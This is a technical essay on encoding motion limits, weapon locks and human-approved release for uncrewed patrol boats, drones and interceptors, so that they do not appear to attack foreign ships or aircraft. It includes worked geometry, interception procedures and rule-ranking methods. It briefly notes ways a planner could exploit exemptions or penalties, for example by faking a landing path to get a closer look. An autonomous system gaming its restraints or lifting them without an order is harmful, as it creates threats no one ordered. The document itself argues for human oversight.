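The patrol boat can still run straight at the frigate at 30 knots with its gun stowed, its radar capped and its lasers off. CUES and the ASEAN air guidelines both advise against simulated attacks, but neither describes the movements that make one up, so engineers have to define those movements before they can limit them.

### Movements that resemble an attack

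An attacking craft has to get close to its target, preferably before the crew can react. It usually closes fast on a steady bearing, meaning that its direction from the ship stays the same as the distance shrinks. An attacking aircraft often flies low, because the curve of the earth hides it for longer. With a radar 20 metres above the water, a frigate can detect an aircraft flying at 1,000 metres from about 80 nautical miles away, but one flying at 30 metres from only about 22. At 480 knots, flying low cuts the warning from ten minutes to less than three.

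A sudden turn towards the ship alarms the crew because they had taken the craft for passing traffic and now have less time to reconsider. Several craft converging from different directions are more alarming because a ship's guns can deal with only a few targets at once.

Ordinary vessels and aircraft show some of these signs every day. A pilot boat approaches a tanker on a steady bearing, and a helicopter delivering mail flies low. Crews become alarmed when several of the signs occur together and nobody has explained them.

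A few navies have already set numerical limits on how aircraft fly near ships. A US Navy training text, copied on the website Navy Flight Manuals, gives aircrew guidelines meant to "preclude confusion of intent". They ban "zooming", which means approaching a vessel threateningly and then breaking off abruptly. Aircrew should not cross a ship's bow closer than one mile, except to get its attention. Below 1,000 feet they should stay at least 500 feet to the side, and they should fly over a ship only when they have to, at 1,000 feet or higher. Software could check all of this except whether an approach is "threatening".

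Ships also harass each other by crossing bows, which *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook* (Friis, 2023) describes as manoeuvring abruptly across another ship's path to force it to turn away. Its example is the Chinese destroyer *Lanzhou* passing within 40 metres of the USS *Decatur*.

### The closest point of approach

Draw a map with the frigate at the centre, distances in nautical miles and speeds in knots. Let r be the other craft's position and v its velocity, both relative to the frigate. If neither changes course or speed, the time until they are closest and the distance between them at that moment are

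t = −(r · v) / |v|²

d = |r + vt|

The dot means multiplying the two eastward parts, multiplying the two northward parts, and adding the results.

Suppose the patrol boat is 3 miles north of a stationary frigate and heading due south at 30 knots. Then r is (0, 3) and v is (0, −30), so r · v is −90 and |v|² is 900. The closest approach is in 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes, at a distance of zero. For a drone 5 miles north and flying south at 100 knots, r · v is −500 and |v|² is 10,000, so it arrives in 3 minutes. If the frigate steams towards the boat at 15 knots, they meet in 4 minutes instead of 6.

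If the boat steers slightly to one side, pointing 10° away from the frigate, it will pass about half a mile off, which is safe. But its bearing from the frigate shifts by only about 2° in the first minute, so a lookout could still think it was coming straight at the ship.

Trainee ship's officers learn to leave much more room. The assessment sheet *Maneuver to avoid risk of collision* requires them to pass at least three nautical miles from another vessel in the open ocean in good visibility. From ten miles away, the boat could do that by steering about 17° to one side. That distance would be a sensible default for a boat on passage, but useless for one that has to identify ships.

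The closest point of approach can also change abruptly. If a boat passing a stationary frigate at one mile turns towards it, the figure drops to zero within seconds and the boat can arrive two minutes later. A monitor therefore has to limit how close the boat gets and how fast it travels, as well as its predicted path.

### Building the motion limits

The simplest limit is a stand-off distance, for example 500 metres for the boat and one nautical mile for a fixed-wing drone. If the designers measure the drone's distance horizontally, the same limit also rules out flying over the ship. The Navy's 500 feet would be too close for most drones. Navy crews fly past ships to inspect them, but a drone with a good camera can do that from a mile away. A barrier function like the one used earlier for braking can enforce the distance.

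A stand-off distance alone would let the boat charge at the frigate and brake hard at the last moment, which is more or less what "zooming" means. The closing speed should therefore fall as the boat gets nearer:

closing speed ≤ (d − d_min) / T

Here d is the distance to the frigate, d_min is the stand-off distance, and T is the minimum warning time the frigate's crew should have. If T is three minutes, the boat is always at least three minutes from the 500-metre line at its current closing speed.

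| Distance to the frigate | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 55 knots |
| 2 nautical miles | 35 knots |
| 1 nautical mile | 15 knots |
| 0.5 nautical miles | 5 knots |

The limit would not affect a 30-knot boat until it was about 1.8 miles from the frigate. The boat would then slow steadily and reach 1,000 metres after seven and a half minutes instead of five. By then it would be moving at about 5 knots, which would look very different to the frigate's crew from an approach at 30.

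The formula needs refining because both ships contribute to the closing speed. If the frigate steams towards the boat, a cap on the total would force the boat to flee. A cap on only the boat's own speed towards the frigate would stop it from following a frigate that was sailing away at 20 knots, even though the gap between them was not shrinking. The monitor should cap either the total closing speed or the boat's own speed towards the frigate, whichever is lower. This avoids both problems and still prevents the boat from charging the frigate.

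A fixed-wing drone cannot slow down like this. With a stand-off of one mile and the same three minutes, its closing speed is capped at 80 knots at 5 miles, 40 at 3 miles and 20 at 2 miles. If it has to fly at 100 knots to stay in the air, it can obey the cap only by turning further from the direct line, to 37°, then 66°, then 78°, so it approaches in a spiral. This is probably a good result, since a crew watching the drone would see its side rather than its nose.

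A separate limit on heading makes that certain. For example, within two miles of the ship, the bow or nose must point at least 20° away from it. The monitor has to check heading as well as path, because an aircraft in a crosswind points partly into the wind. In a 20-knot crosswind, a 100-knot drone flies with its nose about 12° off its direction of travel, so it could point straight at the frigate while on course to miss it comfortably.

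Limits on bank and pitch restrict aerobatics. Accounts differ on how the Chinese fighter showed its weapons to the P-8's crew in 2014. Glaser reports a barrel roll and a closest distance of 30 feet, while Kraska and Pedrozo, in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, describe a vertical climb in front of the P-8 and a closest distance of 50 feet. A bank limit would have prevented the roll and a pitch limit would have prevented the climb, so an engineer who sets both limits does not need to know which account is correct.

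The bank limit should not be too strict, because an aircraft turns by banking. At 100 knots, a drone turns in a radius of about 470 metres with 30° of bank, 270 metres with 45° and 160 metres with 60°. A limit of 30° would make it slower to avoid a collision. A limit of 45° would slow it much less and still prevent any aerobatic roll.

Groups of boats need a separate limit, because six boats could each keep to the speed cap and still arrive around the frigate together from six directions. The navy could allow only one boat from a group within three miles of a foreign warship, while the others wait on the same side. This rule depends on data from the other boats, so it fails if the radio link is lost. A boat that loses the link should act as if another boat is already near the frigate and stay outside the three-mile limit.

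### The cost to ordinary tasks

These limits mostly affect work near other ships.

| Task | Limit that gets in the way | How the platform can still do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a vessel's name or looking at damage | Stand-off distance | A longer lens, or a person's permission to go closer |
| Shadowing a warship | Bow kept off the ship | Follow from one side of its wake |
| Landing on a ship with a foreign vessel nearby | Nose kept off the ship, closing speed | An approach path agreed beforehand, or a wait |
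| Reaching someone in the water near a warship | Closing speed, stand-off distance | A person lifts the limits and tells the warship by radio |
| Searching an area as a group | One boat at a time | Divide the area so that the boats stay apart |

Shadowing is the easiest case to fix. A boat following directly behind a frigate points its bow at the frigate's stern. If it moves about 630 metres to one side while staying a mile away, it can steer the same course as the frigate with its bow pointing 20° away from the ship. The frigate's crew can also see it better there.

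The heading limit is harder to follow during landing, because a fixed-wing drone has to land roughly into the wind and cannot choose its final direction. If a foreign destroyer is following the drone's own carrier, the safe approach may point the nose at the destroyer for a minute or more. The drone could circle until the destroyer moved, but only while its fuel lasted. The navy would do better to define the approach path in advance, announce it by radio and exempt only that path from the heading limit. The exemption should end if the drone leaves the path. Otherwise, a planner might declare a landing as the quickest way to get a close look at the destroyer.

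Choosing T involves a similar tradeoff. If T were ten minutes instead of three, the boat could approach at only about 4 knots from a mile away. No frigate's crew would object to that, but the boat would rarely catch up with anything it had to identify.

### When heading is aim

A boat can head towards a ship while its mounted gun points away, but some weapons are aimed by steering the whole craft. A fighter's cannon is fixed in the airframe and fires where the nose points, and rockets bolted to a boat's deck work the same way. A one-way attack drone destroys its target by flying into it, so it has no separate weapon to turn away. For all of these craft, the gun rule has to become a rule about course.

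Crews may also place an ordinary uncrewed boat in this group. *Ships under attack*, guidance for merchant crews from the Maritime Security Centre Indian Ocean (MSCIO), says a speedboat with several people aboard is unlikely to be an explosive boat, because explosive boats "are usually unmanned or have a solitary occupant". By that reasoning, the patrol boat looks more suspicious than a crewed one before it has done anything. Even if its gun were locked upright, a tanker's master would worry that the hull held explosives.

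For a drone of this kind, the monitor can require every course to miss the ship by the full stand-off distance. To miss a stationary ship by one mile, a drone must point at least 12° away from it at 5 miles, 19° at 3 miles, 30° at 2 miles and 90° at one mile. These angles come from the closest point of approach and widen as the drone gets nearer, unlike a fixed angle of 20°.

The angles keep the drone from aiming at the ship, but they do not give the crew much time if it turns. A drone flying past at 2 miles and 100 knots could reach the deck in only 72 seconds. To give the crew five minutes, it would have to stay more than 8 miles away, and a 480-knot drone would have to stay 40 miles away. At those distances a one-way attack drone is of little use for observation, which is the only peacetime reason to fly one near another navy's ships. The sensible restraint is therefore to keep these weapons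 in their launch tubes in peacetime, with an interlock on the launcher. This gives up about as little as locking out lasers does.

Air forces use fighters to intercept other aircraft. An interceptor approaching from behind points its nose, its cannon and usually its radar toward the aircraft ahead. If its final position is 300 metres to the left and it flies a parallel course at that distance from the start, its nose points 17° away from the other aircraft at a range of one kilometre, but less than 6° away at three kilometres. To keep the angle at 20° at three kilometres, it has to start about a kilometre to the side and move in later. An uncrewed interceptor could easily fly that path. It takes a little longer, but the other crew could see throughout the approach that the nose was pointed past them.

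### Safe conduct in an interception

An interception means flying up to another aircraft to identify it and, if necessary, to direct it somewhere. The most detailed international procedure covers civil aircraft and comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. ICAO's *Annex 2* (2024) treats interception as a last resort and recommends the following steps:

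1. Within 20 nautical miles, the interceptor stops transmitting its altitude.
2. It approaches from behind and takes a position on the left, slightly above and ahead, at first no closer than 300 metres.
3. It calls the other aircraft on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz.
4. It moves in gently at the same level, no closer than it needs to, and takes care not to startle anyone.
5. It leaves in a shallow dive, breaking away gently.

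To tell the other aircraft to follow, the interceptor rocks its wings, waits for an answer and makes a slow level turn. Throughout, it should avoid crossing the other aircraft's flight path, partly because its wake could upset a light aircraft.

The step about altitude exists because airliners carry equipment that detects a nearby aircraft's altitude signal and advises the crew to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. ICAO warns that this equipment may register the interceptor as a collision threat, and that the interceptor might misinterpret the resulting manoeuvre "as an indication of unfriendly intentions". Civil aviation therefore already has a rule to prevent automated advice from causing a manoeuvre that unintentionally appears threatening.

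Military aircraft have less guidance. According to Glaser's *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* (2015), the 2015 US–China annex says that the commander who starts an interception should keep a safe separation and the intercepted crew should avoid reckless manoeuvres. Both should identify themselves and state their intentions in English. The Diplomat also reports, as Tordesillas does not, that "prudent pilots" should avoid aerobatics such as barrel rolls. The ASEAN guidelines ask for similar care when one military aircraft deliberately approaches another, and a footnote in *Guidelines for Air Military Encounters* (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2018) counts unmanned aircraft as military aircraft.

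Kraska and Pedrozo object that the US–China annex lets each side determine safe separation by its own national rules and does not oblige anyone to communicate. Two air forces could therefore encode different distances and both claim to comply. Kraska and Pedrozo also dislike the duty the annex places on the intercepted aircraft. After a Chinese fighter and a US EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided in 2001, China accused the slower American aircraft of turning into the fighter, and they think the new wording lends support to such claims.

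An encoded separation could settle much of that argument because it can allow for the other aircraft's turn. An aircraft that banks 30° towards the interceptor moves about 2.8t² metres sideways in t seconds, whatever its speed.

| Separation | Time until the other aircraft covers it |
|---|---|
| 300 m (ICAO's first position) | 10 seconds |
| 150 m (about 500 feet) | 7 seconds |
| 15 m (about 50 feet) | 2.3 seconds |
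| 9 m (about 30 feet) | 1.8 seconds |

A minimum distance of 300 metres is a good default for an autonomous interceptor. Its cameras can read the other aircraft's markings from there, and it has little reason to go closer. Its software also has ample time to notice if the other aircraft turns and to move away. At 50 feet (about 15 metres), neither a pilot nor a monitor could be sure of avoiding a collision, so the interceptor's commander would be responsible even if the other aircraft turned first.

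An interceptor also needs a limit on closing speed, since both the US–China annex and the ASEAN guidelines warn against an "uncontrolled closure rate". The formula used for the boat works here too, with a stand-off distance of 300 metres and 30 seconds of notice. The limit is then 90 metres per second at three kilometres, 23 at one kilometre and 10 at 600 metres.

### What an uncrewed interceptor could do

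Software could carry out most of the flying, but several steps assume that two pilots can see each other.

| Step | Could software do it? | What may still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Stop transmitting altitude | Yes | Nothing |
| Approach from behind and to the left | Yes, if it tracks the other aircraft well | Choosing the right-hand side in bad weather or near mountains |
| Call on 121.5 MHz | Yes, with recorded phrases | Understanding an unexpected reply |
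| Move in without startling anyone | It can keep to limits on distance and speed | Noticing that the other crew is alarmed |
| Signal and check the answer | It can rock its wings and flash its lights | Recognising the answer |
| Break away in a shallow dive | Yes | Nothing |
| Warn by crossing the nose | Yes, but it should not decide to | The decision |

The intercepted pilot's answers cause the most trouble for software. ICAO considers it essential that the interceptor's pilot is satisfied that the other pilot has noticed the interception and acknowledged the signals. A camera could probably detect an airliner rocking its wings in daylight, but at night the other pilot answers with lights. According to the table of signals in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *National Security and Interception Procedures* (2015), switching all the lights on and off regularly means "cannot comply",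 while flashing them irregularly means "in distress". Software could time the flashes, but a nervous pilot may not keep a regular rhythm. If the software confused the two signals, it could report an aircraft in distress as one that refused to obey. An operator should look at the video before anyone acts on such an answer.

An operator can also handle the radio. For crews with no common language, ICAO provides a short list of phrases, such as "follow" and "you land", each of which is transmitted twice. Software could speak these and recognise most of the standard answers, which include "can not", "am lost" and "mayday". If the link to the operator failed, the interceptor should withdraw because, although it could still fly the remaining steps, nobody could judge an unusual reply.

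The other pilot must also notice the interceptor and understand what it is. A drone with a three-metre wingspan, 300 metres away, looks about as wide as the full moon. A pilot looking in the right direction will see it but may not recognise it as an official interceptor, and it has no cockpit to look into. Bright lights, clear markings and an early radio call would help. According to The Diplomat, the US–China annex also asks aircrew to refrain from "unfriendly physical gestures", which an aircraft with nobody aboard cannot make.

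Some official signals would break the limits described above. If an intercepted aircraft does not obey, the US procedure allows the interceptor to fly across its path, starting slightly below it and staying at least 500 feet away. If that fails, the pilot may repeat the manoeuvre in a climbing turn while firing flares. A pilots' guide in the FAA's *Intercept Procedures* (2015) gives the meaning as "Warning! Turn now in direction of fighter." Under the UK government's more cautious *NPA 25 18*, a draft rule for British military flying, an aircraft that must give way to another should avoid passing over, under or in front of it unless well clear.

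A limit that forbids crossing the nose and a lock on the flare launcher would therefore stop an uncrewed interceptor from giving a recognised warning. This loss is acceptable because the manoeuvre is deliberately alarming, and the other crew has to know that an officer ordered it. The software can include it as a fixed routine that keeps at least 500 feet away and runs only when a named person approves it. The milder signal for "you may proceed" is an abrupt climbing turn of at least 90° that does not cross the other aircraft's path. An uncrewed interceptor can instead give this message by radio and leave in the shallow dive.

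ICAO rules out practice interceptions of civil aircraft, but *GM2 SERA.11015 Interception*, the version from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), permits them if the pilot and operator have agreed beforehand. An air force could hire an airliner to rehearse interceptions by an autonomous aircraft, then ask the airliner's crew whether anything it did startled them, since no sensor could measure that.

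Development of uncrewed interceptors has so far concentrated on combat. In late 2025 two jet-powered uncrewed aircraft, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish manufacturer Baykar's Kızılelma, each destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. Ukraine uses large numbers of small interceptor drones that stop Russian attack drones by flying into them, so none of ICAO's steps after the approach applies to these interceptors. The Ghost Bat and the Kızılelma could in principle fly a peacetime interception, but firing missiles at target drones does little to prepare them for flying beside an aircraft with people aboard and finding out what its pilot intends.

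### Testing the limits on the 2023 Black Sea collision

On 14 March 2023, a Russian Su-27 fighter struck a US MQ-9, a large propeller-driven drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea, and the drone was lost. Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighter had dumped fuel and flown in front of the drone. Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the MQ-9. A video the US military released shows a fighter approaching from behind and releasing fuel as it passes.

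The case is a useful test because it involved a piloted fighter and an uncrewed drone. Suppose the Su-27 had also been uncrewed, with the motion limits built in.

| What the fighter did, on the US account | Limit | Would it have stopped the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Approached from behind | Approach side | No, this is the recommended side |
| Passed close at high speed | Closing speed that falls with distance | Yes |
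| Flew in front of the drone | No crossing ahead | Yes |
| Dumped fuel on it | None of the motion limits | No |
| Struck it | 300-metre separation | Yes, if its radar was tracking the drone correctly |

The separation limit provides most of the protection. It would have prevented the collision and kept the fighter too far away to spray the drone accurately, and it would have applied whatever the planner was trying to achieve.

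The limit must cover only a corridor along the drone's path, for example one extending 300 metres to each side and several kilometres long. A ban on flying anywhere ahead of the drone would rule out ICAO's signalling position, which is slightly ahead and to the left.

INCSEA and the ASEAN guidelines mention launching or discharging objects. An engineer who worked through those lists would lock the flare launcher and the weapons, but few would think of the fuel-dump valve, which lets an aircraft lose weight before an emergency landing. An interlock can keep the valve shut when another aircraft is within, say, five kilometres, unless somebody has declared an emergency. It is easy to build because it depends almost entirely on the aircraft's own state. To catch such omissions, engineers should go through everything that an aircraft can release, shine or transmit, as well as the acts that the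 agreements name.

The limits would have created one practical difficulty for a fighter intercepting a propeller-driven drone. The fighter cannot comfortably fly as slowly as the drone, so it cannot stay beside it. If it flew 100 knots faster, the cap on closing speed would make it pass about a kilometre to one side. The FAA procedure already addresses this speed difference by having the interceptor fly a series of racetrack-shaped loops and rock its wings each time it passes the slower aircraft.

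The MQ-9's operators would have seen wing-rocking only if a camera happened to be pointing the right way. Shugart notes that the US–China air annex gives little guidance on how uncrewed aircraft should deal with each other, and that its rules for avoiding collisions are ambiguous when applied to them. Whether INCSEA protected the drone at all is a separate legal question, which the designers of a monitor can avoid by treating every aircraft as if it had a crew. If they left drones off the list of protected aircraft, the software would permit everything that the Su-27 did.

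All this assumes that nobody wanted to get rid of the drone. A pilot who dumps fuel on another aircraft while passing it is probably doing so on purpose, perhaps under orders. Commanders who wanted an uncrewed fighter to harass the MQ-9 would have lifted the limits or never installed them. With the limits in place, the fighter could still have followed the drone for hours, photographed it and radioed its operators from a kilometre away.

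## Self-defence, wartime release and conflicts between rules

A navy that locks its patrol boats' guns upright also needs a way to unlock them, because a boat under attack must aim before it can shoot back. Release is the authorised lifting of an encoded restraint, for self-defence or for war. The design of the release matters as much as the design of the lock, because anyone or anything that can release the gun can also use it to threaten a foreign ship.

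### What rules of engagement allow

Most navies keep their rules of engagement secret, but the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is an unclassified model that any nation can adapt. It separates a person's right to defend themselves from a nation's right to do so, which only the highest authorities may invoke. Between these is unit self-defence, a commander's right to defend their unit, and other units of the same nation, against an attack or imminent attack. The commander should give a warning if there is time, and may use force only if other means have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough.

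The US rules are firmer. According to *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for American military lawyers, unit commanders have both a right and an obligation to defend their units, and limits on how they carry out a mission never remove either. They should try to calm the situation if time permits, but they don't have to. Hostile intent requires an imminent threat, but "imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate.

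A lock would therefore be hard to reconcile with these rules if a US commander could not lift it in time, but one that the commander can lift quickly is much easier to defend, because it mainly restricts what the boat does by itself. The chapter also gives a reason for the lock, since one purpose of rules of engagement is to avoid pushing a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response.

In war, once a senior US authority has declared a force hostile, American units may attack it because of its identity, even if it has done nothing threatening. A wartime release could likewise lift the restraints towards the declared enemy while keeping them towards neutral ships.

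### Defending a boat with nobody aboard

Neither text deals with uncrewed platforms directly. Individual self-defence cannot apply to an empty boat, because no one is aboard to defend. Unit self-defence could apply, but the right belongs to a commander, who may be ashore and responsible for ten boats. The US definition of a hostile act covers attacks on American forces and on designated property, so that commander could probably use force in response to an attack on the boat, but that wouldn't imply that the boat's software has its own right of self-defence.

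How much force the commander may use is less clear. Cole and colleagues note that some nations' laws restrict deadly force in defence of property, and that nations disagree about when it is lawful if nobody's life is in danger. Suppose three men in a speedboat try to tow the patrol boat away. Shooting them would save only the boat, and a government might reasonably prefer to lose it. If the patrol boat is escorting a crewed ship and the speedboat turns towards that ship, the commander is defending people, and the case for releasing the gun is much stronger.

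### Ways to lift the restraint

| Release design | Who decides, and when | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release for each event | An officer, during the encounter | The decision fits the circumstances | It needs time and a working radio link |
| Mode set before departure | A commander, before the boat sails | No delay at sea | It may be wrong by the time an encounter happens |
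| Limit by area or time | A commander, before or during the mission | No delay, with a limited effect | It depends on an accurate position and clock, and covers everyone in the area |
| The platform's own judgement | Software, during the encounter | Fast, and needs no link | A mistake produces a threat that nobody ordered |

Rules of engagement already provide for most of these ways to release a restraint. In the Sanremo model, a senior commander can require their approval before anyone uses a particular rule. The approval can cover a single case or a set period, area or mission. Release by the platform's own judgement is the only one without a counterpart in the model, because no commander approves it.

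A mode set before departure suits a declared war, but in peacetime it gives the commander two poor choices. With the restraint lifted, the boat's planner can point the gun at any frigate it is photographing, and with the restraint on, the boat cannot shoot back. A boat that leaves port during a war and then loses contact could also be aiming at enemy ships a week after a ceasefire, so every release of the restraint should expire unless someone renews it.

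An area limit is more precise, but the area may also contain a neutral frigate. An opponent could send false satellite-navigation signals to make the boat's software place it inside the area when it is outside. If the boat's position or clock is in doubt, the restraint should apply again.

Release for each event is the best default in peacetime. It should also be narrow. An officer could release the gun towards one named contact for two minutes, with the lasers still off and the trigger still locked. Aiming and firing need separate approvals, since an officer may want to warn another vessel without shooting at it. The boat should record who gave each approval, when, and for which contact. (Whether a rival could check the state of the lock is a question for agreements between states.)

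### When the software judges intent

The restraint exists because a planner's own calculations might lead it to aim at a ship. Automatic release allows this again whenever the software wrongly classifies the ship as hostile. Supporters can argue that automatic release keeps the restraint in ordinary encounters and lifts it only in an attack, but that would be true only if the software never made mistakes.

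Even rare mistakes would outnumber real attacks. Suppose a fleet meets 200 foreign vessels a day, or 73,000 a year, and the software wrongly classifies one harmless vessel in a thousand as hostile. It would release a gun by mistake about 73 times a year. If it also correctly identified one real attack that year, 73 of the 74 releases would threaten harmless vessels without an order.

People make the same kind of mistake. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they believed it was a fighter descending to attack. The ship's recordings showed that the airliner was climbing. Software might have read the altitude correctly, but the crew's error also came from expecting an attack, and designers would have to build a similar expectation into any program that judges intent. The US test for an imminent threat gives them little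 help, because it is based on an assessment of all the facts and circumstances known at the time.

An opponent could also cause the mistake on purpose. In a letter to the defence secretary, the US senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded autonomous weapons to cause incidents that make the United States lose access to foreign bases. If release is automatic, an opponent might need only to make a few fast runs at the patrol boat and film it lowering its gun.

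The worst case is an encounter between two boats that both have automatic release. The first wrongly classifies a sharp turn by the second as a threat and aims its gun. The second correctly detects the aimed gun, classifies it as a sign of hostile intent and aims back, which appears to confirm the first boat's classification. This could happen within ten seconds, before an officer on either side had looked at a screen.

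A stricter version would release the gun only after a hostile act, such as bullets striking the hull. Sensors can detect an impact more reliably than hostile intent, though floating debris also hits hulls. A better use for an impact sensor is to trigger defences that threaten nobody and that the boat can carry out with its gun locked, such as turning away, making smoke and alerting the operator.

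### The first exchange of fire

Naval officers may object that a ship with locked guns will lose the first exchange of fire, which at sea may be the only one. Waiting for a person to decide can indeed lead to deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The crew had been tracking the aircraft but did not fire in the ship's defence.

How much the delay matters depends on the attacker's speed. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach shore through a geostationary satellite, and a command takes as long to return, so people account for most of the wait. Assume it takes 20 seconds for the picture to arrive, an operator to recognise the attack, and an officer to approve the release. The gun then needs up to five more to come down and turn. With automatic release, the whole sequence might take five seconds.

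| Attacker | Distance covered in 25 seconds (human release) | Distance covered in 5 seconds (automatic release) |
|---|---|---|
| Boat at 40 knots | 510 m | 100 m |
| Drone at 100 knots | 1,290 m | 260 m |
| Missile at 300 m/s | 7,500 m | 1,500 m |

If the machine gun is effective to 1,500 metres, the operator has to recognise an attacking boat at about 2,000 metres and a drone at about 2,800. Both are feasible in clear weather, especially if the software alerts the operator whenever a fast craft comes within three miles. A 40-knot boat takes four and a half minutes to cover that distance, so the operator can start watching it well before having to decide. The release could then take two or three seconds. Human release is too slow against the missile unless the defending boat detects it many kilometres away, but a machine gun is a poor defence against missiles in any case.

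If the other vessel is already aiming at the boat from a mile away, its first burst will arrive within seconds. Even automatic release would be too slow, because the gun would still have to move to aim. Only a gun that was already aimed could return fire in time, and the restraints exist to stop ships from taking precautionary aim at each other. Crews that follow CUES accept the same disadvantage with their own lives at risk, and a navy gives up less by accepting it for a boat with no one aboard.

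The objection is stronger when the enemy jams the radio link, since no officer can then release the gun. Losing the link should not by itself unlock the gun, because links also fail in bad weather. The boat can withdraw with its gun locked. If a commander has good reason to expect an attack, they can approve a release in advance for a few hours and a small area, and take responsibility for it. An escort boat can receive its release from the captain of the ship it protects, over a short-range link that is harder to jam.

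The objection is strongest for a large uncrewed warship that defends a fleet against missiles. Twenty seconds may be too long in that case, and the navy may need to let the ship engage incoming missiles automatically when an attack is likely. The navy can limit that permission to objects that fly like missiles and keep the restraints in force towards ships and crewed aircraft.

### US policy in 2026

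The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department updated it in January 2023 but left the core unchanged, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Weapon designs must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

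The directive also aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, lists causes that include human error, coding errors and degraded communications. But the directive defines an unintended engagement by the damage it does to people or objects the operators did not mean to target, so the term does not cover a gun that follows a frigate's bridge for ten minutes without firing. A navy could therefore comply with the directive and still field boats that make threats no one ordered.

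The 2023 text does not require a senior-level review of weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, provided that an operator supervises the weapons and they engage objects, not people. The department evidently accepts that an uncrewed vessel may be worth defending by force.

This text may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version seems to have been announced publicly, so the 2023 wording remains the best available guide. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision schedule.

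The memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or prevent its use. A manufacturer could still build in a lock on the restraints, but the navy would have to control their release.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law with more detailed requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would need human supervision, a means of intervention, and records of how they selected targets. They would also have to comply with rules of engagement and applicable treaties. This requirement would cover INCSEA but not a voluntary code such as CUES. A new register of failures would include unintended behaviour and near misses, which could include aiming a weapon without orders, even if it was not fired.

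Official statements about human control are less consistent. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop". Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisages systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If a navy let AI lift a ship's encounter restraints in this way, the ship could aim its gun at a frigate before the monitoring officer noticed.

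Other published positions are similarly general. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle that calls for appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter's summary of press reports, says that in November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" an accord on autonomous weapons over two years, without committing to a binding treaty. Those talks concern weapons that select and kill targets, and none of these positions mentions a weapon that only aims.

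### When two rules conflict

A vessel may also have to break a restraint when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a cheaper patrol boat has a bow gun locked level and straight ahead, so that turning the boat also turns the gun. The boat is heading north at 10 knots in a crowded strait when a fishing boat stops 150 metres ahead with its nets spread to the right. A tanker is close on the left, and a container ship is coming up behind at 12 knots. The only clear water lies on a heading of 070°, but a foreign frigate has stopped three-quarters of a mile away, bearing 040°. With θ at 20°, the patrol boat breaks the pointing rule as it turns from 020° to 060°.

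The monitor would block the right turn if the gun rule were absolute, and the boat would hit something. Making the rule only a penalty would let the boat avoid the collision, but its planner could then also break the rule just to get a better photograph.

Andrea Censi and colleagues developed an alternative for self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome complies with the rule and rises with the seriousness of the breach. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse than y, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule.

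In this case the navy might rank avoiding collisions first, keeping the gun off foreign ships second, and staying on schedule third.

| Action | Speed of impact | Time the gun points within 20° of the frigate | Delay to the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 10 knots (fishing boat) | 0 s | Patrol ends |
| Stop | 12 knots (container ship) | 0 s | Patrol ends |
| Turn left | 5 knots (tanker, glancing) | 0 s | Patrol ends |
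| Turn right at 5° per second | None | 8 s | 5 minutes |
| Turn right at 10° per second | None | 4 s | 6 minutes |

The collision rule eliminates the first three actions, however well they do on the gun rule. The gun rule then favours the faster turn, and the extra minute doesn't matter because the schedule ranks lower. Turning straight back north would sweep the gun across the frigate again, so under the same ranking the boat holds its new heading until it can return without doing so.

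Every action here breaks at least one rule, but the ranking still determines which action to take. If the right turn were also blocked, the ranking would have the boat turn left and scrape the tanker at 5 knots. Under a ranking, unlike under a penalty, a large gain on a minor rule can never outweigh a breach of a major one.

Rulebooks can leave some rules unranked, and then the software may find no single best action. Suppose the navy has not ranked the gun rule against the stand-off distance. On one escape route, the boat's gun points at the frigate for four seconds and the boat passes 400 metres away. On another, the gun points at the frigate for eight seconds but the boat stays 600 metres away. Each route is better on one rule, so the software could choose either. The engineers should search for such cases in simulation and ask officers to settle them before the boat sails. Censi and colleagues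 show that designers can add priorities later without undoing those they have already set.

A strict ranking also works poorly in heavy traffic, where there is always some risk of collision. If the top rule counted every tiny risk, the boat could point its gun at the frigate to reduce the chance of a collision from one in a million to one in two million. The collision score should therefore stay at zero until the danger is serious, for example until the predicted path passes within 50 metres of another vessel. The monitor has to apply the same ranking as the planner, or it would block the manoeuvre that avoids a collision.

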